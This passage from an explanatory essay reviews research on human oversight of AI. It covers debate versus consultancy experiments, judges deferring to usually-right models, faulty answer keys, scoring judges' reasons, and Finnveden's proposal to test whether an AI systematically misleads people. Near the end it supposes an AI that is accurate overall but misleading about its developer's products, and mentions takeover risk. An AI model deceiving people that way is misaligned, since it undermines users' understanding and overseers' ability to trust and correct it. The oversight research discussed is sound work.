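Judging people by their explanations seems to have improved the explanations more than the forecasts. In the same year, some forecasters knew the organisers would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. After adjusting for training, teamwork and superforecaster status, Karvetski and colleagues found that these forecasters wrote about 21 more words per explanation. Their accuracy rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the benefit of the training.

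All these explanations predate modern chatbots, which can add comparison classes and counterarguments to a forecast without making it more accurate. The ministry could check whether memos with high rubric scores also contain more accurate forecasts. If that link weakened after analysts got a chatbot, the rubric would have become a worse guide to their judgment.

### Quicker tests

Researchers have also looked for ways to identify good forecasters without running a tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with tasks on skills that forecasters need. Scores on the test account for 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. Sensitivity to base rates and the ability to update a probability on new evidence both helped predict accuracy, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

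De Neufville's post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes an earlier version of the test, which includes a task that checks whether people wrongly treat 9 in 100 as a bigger proportion than 1 in 10. The tasks alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in forecasting performance, and the full test for more than 60%. The forecasting questions still take a month or more to resolve, but the researchers can score answers against other people's past forecasts, so a ministry wouldn't need a large crowd of its own.

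The test is better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones. About a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile, so a ministry that hired only the top quarter would have rejected them. The test is more useful for comparing groups, such as analysts who have used a chatbot for a year and analysts who haven't.

As with the critical thinking tests, everyone would have to take it under supervision, and a good score wouldn't show that an analyst had used these skills in the grain memo.

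### What forecasting leaves out

Tournaments need many questions, so forecasters have little time for each. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes forecasters who spent longer preparing a talk about one question than they usually spent on a question in a tournament with big prizes. Someone who makes good quick estimates on thirty topics may not be good at analyzing one topic for two weeks.

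Most policy questions are also about what would happen if the government did something. Suppose the ministry asks whether buying extra grain now would prevent a shortage. If it buys the grain and no shortage follows, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can score a forecast of what would follow a purchase only if the ministry buys, and even an accurate forecast may not show whether the purchase made a difference. Ministries tend to buy grain when they already expect a shortage, so shortages could be more common after purchases even if the purchases help prevent them.

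Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This solves the problem inside the game, but it's unclear how far the results apply to grain markets.

Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones either. Superforecasters have an excellent record in geopolitics. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most, while AI experts did better. An analyst's record on export bans might be a poor guide to her judgment of a technology that could change farming.

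Questions about the distant future take too long to resolve to be of much use as a test. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) could score forecasts over periods of up to 25 years only because people had made them in 1988 and 1997. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but this finding came too late to help anyone decide in 1997 whether to trust a particular analyst.

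Forecasting also leaves out most conceptual reasoning, because whoever writes the question has to settle the definitions first. Before anyone can forecast whether the neighbour will "restrict" exports, someone must decide whether slow customs inspections count. Working out that inspections can stop trade as effectively as a ban may be the most valuable part of the memo, but it doesn't improve the analyst's Brier score.

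Ethical questions never resolve. Suppose the ministry could keep bread cheap at home by buying grain that poorer countries need. Forecasts can help it estimate how much prices would rise in each place, but no later event will show whether it was right to put its own citizens first.

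## Use in research on human oversight of AI

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and many organisations have someone check an AI's work before they use it. Both practices depend on people being able to tell good work from bad. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) warns that once people can't, their ratings may reward work that only looks good. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people, often with help from an AI, can judge AI work they could not fully check unaided.

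Suppose an AI writes a trade ministry's memos and the analysts only approve or reject them. A second AI then starts explaining each memo to the analysts, and they approve more memos. The analysts may have become better at recognising sound memos, or the explanations may just have made them more willing to agree. Researchers can't tell which happened from the approval rate alone.

### Questions that the judge can't answer

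Researchers usually pick questions with known answers and recruit people, called *judges*, who lack the knowledge to answer them. This imitates a future in which AI knows far more than the people overseeing it. The judges get AI help, such as a chatbot they can question, and the researchers count how many questions the judges answer correctly.

In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a language model about exam and reading comprehension questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using the model did better than either people or the model alone.

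Another method is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer that is right only half the time.

Studies of debate have had mixed results, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AIs also helped weaker AI judges in this situation. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on tasks without a hidden text, debate wasn't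 consistently better than letting the judges answer directly.

### Comparing the judge with the AI

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions about grain exports and gets 90 right. An analyst sees each answer and accepts or rejects it. She accepts 86 of the 90 right answers and rejects 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so she scores 88. Suppose also that she would have got 60% right by herself, whether or not the AI was right:

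| | All 100 questions | 90 where the AI is right | 10 where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Analyst with the AI | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| AI alone | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The AI raised one person's overall score by 28 points, but on the ten questions where the AI needed correcting, her right answers fell from six to two. She would have scored 90, the *deference baseline*, by accepting every AI answer without reading it.

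If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of its right answers and rejects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is

$$as + (1-a)c$$

This is higher than $a$ only if the judge catches more errors than the number of right answers she rejects, which means that

$$\frac{c}{1-s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The analyst rejects 20% of the wrong answers and 4.4% of the right ones. She is 4.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, so she can tell them apart to some extent. But to do better than accepting every answer, she would have to be more than 9 times as likely if the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time. As AI improves, people will find it harder to do better than accepting every answer, even if they stay just as good at spotting errors.

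Scoring below the baseline isn't always a failure. If approving a wrong answer did ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, accepting everything would do 100 units of damage, while the analyst's decisions would do only 84. Deferring to the AI is also risky if the ministry doesn't know how accurate it is or suspects it may be deceptive.

A study should report the accuracy of the judges alone, the judges with help and the AI alone, and split the judges' results by whether the AI was right. The split is only useful if the AI gives enough wrong answers. Catching two errors out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Consultancy avoids this problem by making the AI wrong half the time, but a judge who always agrees with it then scores only 50%, so the results are weaker evidence of how people treat an AI that is usually right.

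### An AI that is right most of the time

Recchia and colleagues studied that situation in two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right, and answered again. GPT-3.5's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read its arguments for both options before they started.

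Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with GPT-3.5's help, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (38%) got the question right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 82% right when GPT-3.5 was right.

People who read both arguments did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was not clearly different from the other group's (73% against 69%). Their Brier scores were worse, probably because the other group deferred more confidently to an AI that was right three times out of four.

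In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as people with it got 73% right, compared with 74% for people without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone.

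After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even among participants who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Someone who finds support for one of the AI's claims may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere.

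This is plausible, but both randomized groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. For some questions, a quick search may lead people to the wrong answer whether or not they have seen the AI's. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some people to do their research before seeing the AI's answer.

Ten other people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The researchers didn't assign these ten at random, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 lowered anyone's score. But we would expect scores close to 75% if most people in the main experiment largely deferred to GPT-4.

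Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that people may have succeeded more by using their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model otherwise than by cross-examining the model.

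That strategy can beat both the person and the AI. If an analyst knows a fifth of the answers and the AI gets 70% right, whether or not she knows the answer, she will score

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 76\%$$

without spotting a single bad argument. The advantage shrinks as AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would score 96%, only one point more than the AI.

People probably ask the model more about questions they find hard, so the message counts don't prove that questioning it was useless. The reading questions showed no such pattern, so this explanation may apply to only one of the two tasks.

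### Help that works only when the AI is right

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. An AI rater with web search judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of the human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the human majority was correct more often, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI rater's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

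The researchers then tried several ways of helping people with those 280 sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did much better on the sentences it had judged correctly, but worse on the others. Showing them only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages helped less, but did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The test had 122 questions, so the lead over the AI amounts to less than one question.

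*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when they heard a debate, and went from 61% to 60% when they heard a single adviser. The adviser's effect depended on whether it was right. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong, so the overall figure barely changed.

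| Study | Help | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8 | +3 (could be chance) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likely answers, explained | +17 | +5 (could be chance) |
| Rahman and colleagues | A single adviser | +22 | −23 |

The effects can also change with practice. When Jain and colleagues tested more experienced raters, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

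Carro and colleagues asked people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single adviser. The 41% starting score may be partly bad luck, and people who are guessing will tend to score closer to 50% the second time. Two other groups that read debates improved by 11 and 4 points, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 17 points.

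Five commercial AI models, which Carro and colleagues class as less capable than the debaters, got about 85% to 93% of these questions right before reading any debate. People would have done far better by asking one of those models and accepting its answer. Debate is meant for AI that people can't trust to answer honestly, so accepting its answer may not be an option. But a study that leaves out this comparison can make a form of help look more useful than it is.

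Help can also save time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt collection cases against legal requirements. Those with an AI assistant that quoted the case files were 6% more accurate and took 26% less time. In one experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in AI agents' work faster. It also made them more confident but not meaningfully more accurate, so time and confidence can't be used as measures of accuracy.

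### When the answer key is wrong

All of these figures depend on the researchers knowing the right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the researchers at first marked several of these correct answers wrong. When they asked the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions.

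A faulty answer key most distorts the results for questions where the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and the key marks ten of its answers wrong, but four of those are right. An analyst who rejects four of the six real errors and accepts the four right answers has caught 67% of the errors, but the key would give her a figure of 40%. Her score on all 100 questions would fall by only four points, so the researchers might not notice the problem.

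Researchers have more reason to recheck the key when a strong AI disagrees with it than when it agrees, so errors shared by the key and the AI go unnoticed. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so shared errors are possible there too. Rechecking a random sample of the answers that match the key would help find them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also separates the AI's real errors from cases where the grader failed to recognise a right answer and cases where the question or key was faulty.

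In fields such as law, the answer key is a set of human judgments. Worledge and colleagues had three law students check each court case and used the majority's view as the key. On the five requirements where the answers varied, the students agreed 88% to 97% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.50 to 0.77. A majority vote can't correct a misreading that most of the students share.

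### Scoring the judge's reasons

Accuracy doesn't show why a judge was right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to agree. Six people learned nothing useful, four apparently gave the opposite of the answer they intended, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by asking someone else.

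In the other 40 conversations, people had caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. By this count, people overcame GPT-3.5's mistakes through questioning in 21% of cases, not 38%. Scoring the judges' reasons could reveal this difference in other studies. But the researchers didn't analyze the conversations of people who got these questions wrong this way, so we can't tell how often good questioning failed.

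Reasoning scores might also help when no answer key exists, the situation oversight research is meant to prepare for. In the study of forced choices by Marcoci and colleagues, texts that experts judged better reasoned tended to have more accurate answers. If the same is true of people who oversee AI, the ministry could use their reasons to decide whose approval of a memo to trust when nobody can check the memo itself. Researchers could test this by scoring judges' reasons on some questions and seeing whether the scores predict accuracy on new, harder ones. The scores would have to predict accuracy better than the judges' earlier accuracy and confidence do.

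Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 72 new questions while imitating the way each participant had questioned it. Its usual accuracy on these questions was 75%, and the best participant's method raised this to 84.9%. Even this gain may not reflect skill at judging arguments. The researchers suspect that the participant's long conversations gave GPT-3.5 more opportunity to reconsider.

Reasoning scores are also noisy. With a single rater as unreliable as those who tested the US intelligence rubric, a true correlation of 0.4 between reasoning quality and accuracy would be measured as 0.24. More raters would reduce the noise, but a question that is too hard for the judge may also be too hard for the people scoring her reasons.

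Raters may then rely on how convincing the text sounds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs that an AI's answer was accurate. Raters could similarly give a high reasoning score to a judge who repeats a fluent but mistaken argument from the AI, and a low one to a judge who correctly writes "this contradicts what it told me earlier".

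AI raters don't remove the problem, because they can disagree about what counts as a bad reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI raters looked for science solutions that reached the right answer without doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, two flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%. Checking each step doesn't settle whether a solution has this flaw, since every step can be correct. Although AI models wrote these solutions, a human judge can also give reasons that are all true but don't support her verdict.

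For now, reasoning scores are safer as a way to explain results on questions with known answers than as a replacement for those answers.

### Whether people understand more after talking to an AI

Most oversight experiments test whether people can judge a particular answer. Finnveden proposes a broader test in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Independent evaluators would check whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related topics with an AI. If people get systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them. This test is similar to Trattner's Epistemic Transfer Effect, but it evaluates the AI rather than a way of practising.

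Finnveden also wants experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions that are hard to verify, such as questions of policy, strategy and philosophy. People who build technology usually get clear feedback, because a machine either works or doesn't. A bad policy argument may go unnoticed for years, so AI could get much better at building things without helping people understand the world equally well. Finnveden thinks this matters a great deal, because most powerful people don't want AI to take over and would let it happen mainly by misjudging the risk. He would more than halve his estimate of the probability of a takeover if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about the risk.

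An average score could miss the kind of deception that worries Finnveden. The analyst in the example above gained 28 points overall while getting worse on the ten questions where the AI was wrong. An AI that was accurate about almost everything but misleading about its developer's products could improve people's average in the same way. Finnveden partly addresses this by suggesting that evaluators compare an AI's behaviour on similar questions that do and don't touch on political or commercial interests. The evaluators would still have to guess which interests to look for.

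A fall in people's scores wouldn't show that an AI had misled them on purpose. It may have made unintentional mistakes, or people may have misremembered its answers. Evaluators would need a pretest and a comparison group that read about the topic without AI.

The harder problem is that such tests need questions with known answers, while Finnveden is most interested in questions that are hard to verify. Researchers could use policy questions that have been settled, but people or the AI may already know the answers. They could also use forecasts, but those leave out ethics and most philosophy. Arguments that lead people to the truth about wheat prices may not do so about what the ministry owes to poorer countries.

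The results could also help people who want to mislead, because an experiment that compares ways of arguing for true and false claims will show which ones work for false claims. Finnveden's measure accounts for this by comparing how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. A method that made true and false claims equally persuasive would score no better on this measure, but a company could still use the method to sell something.
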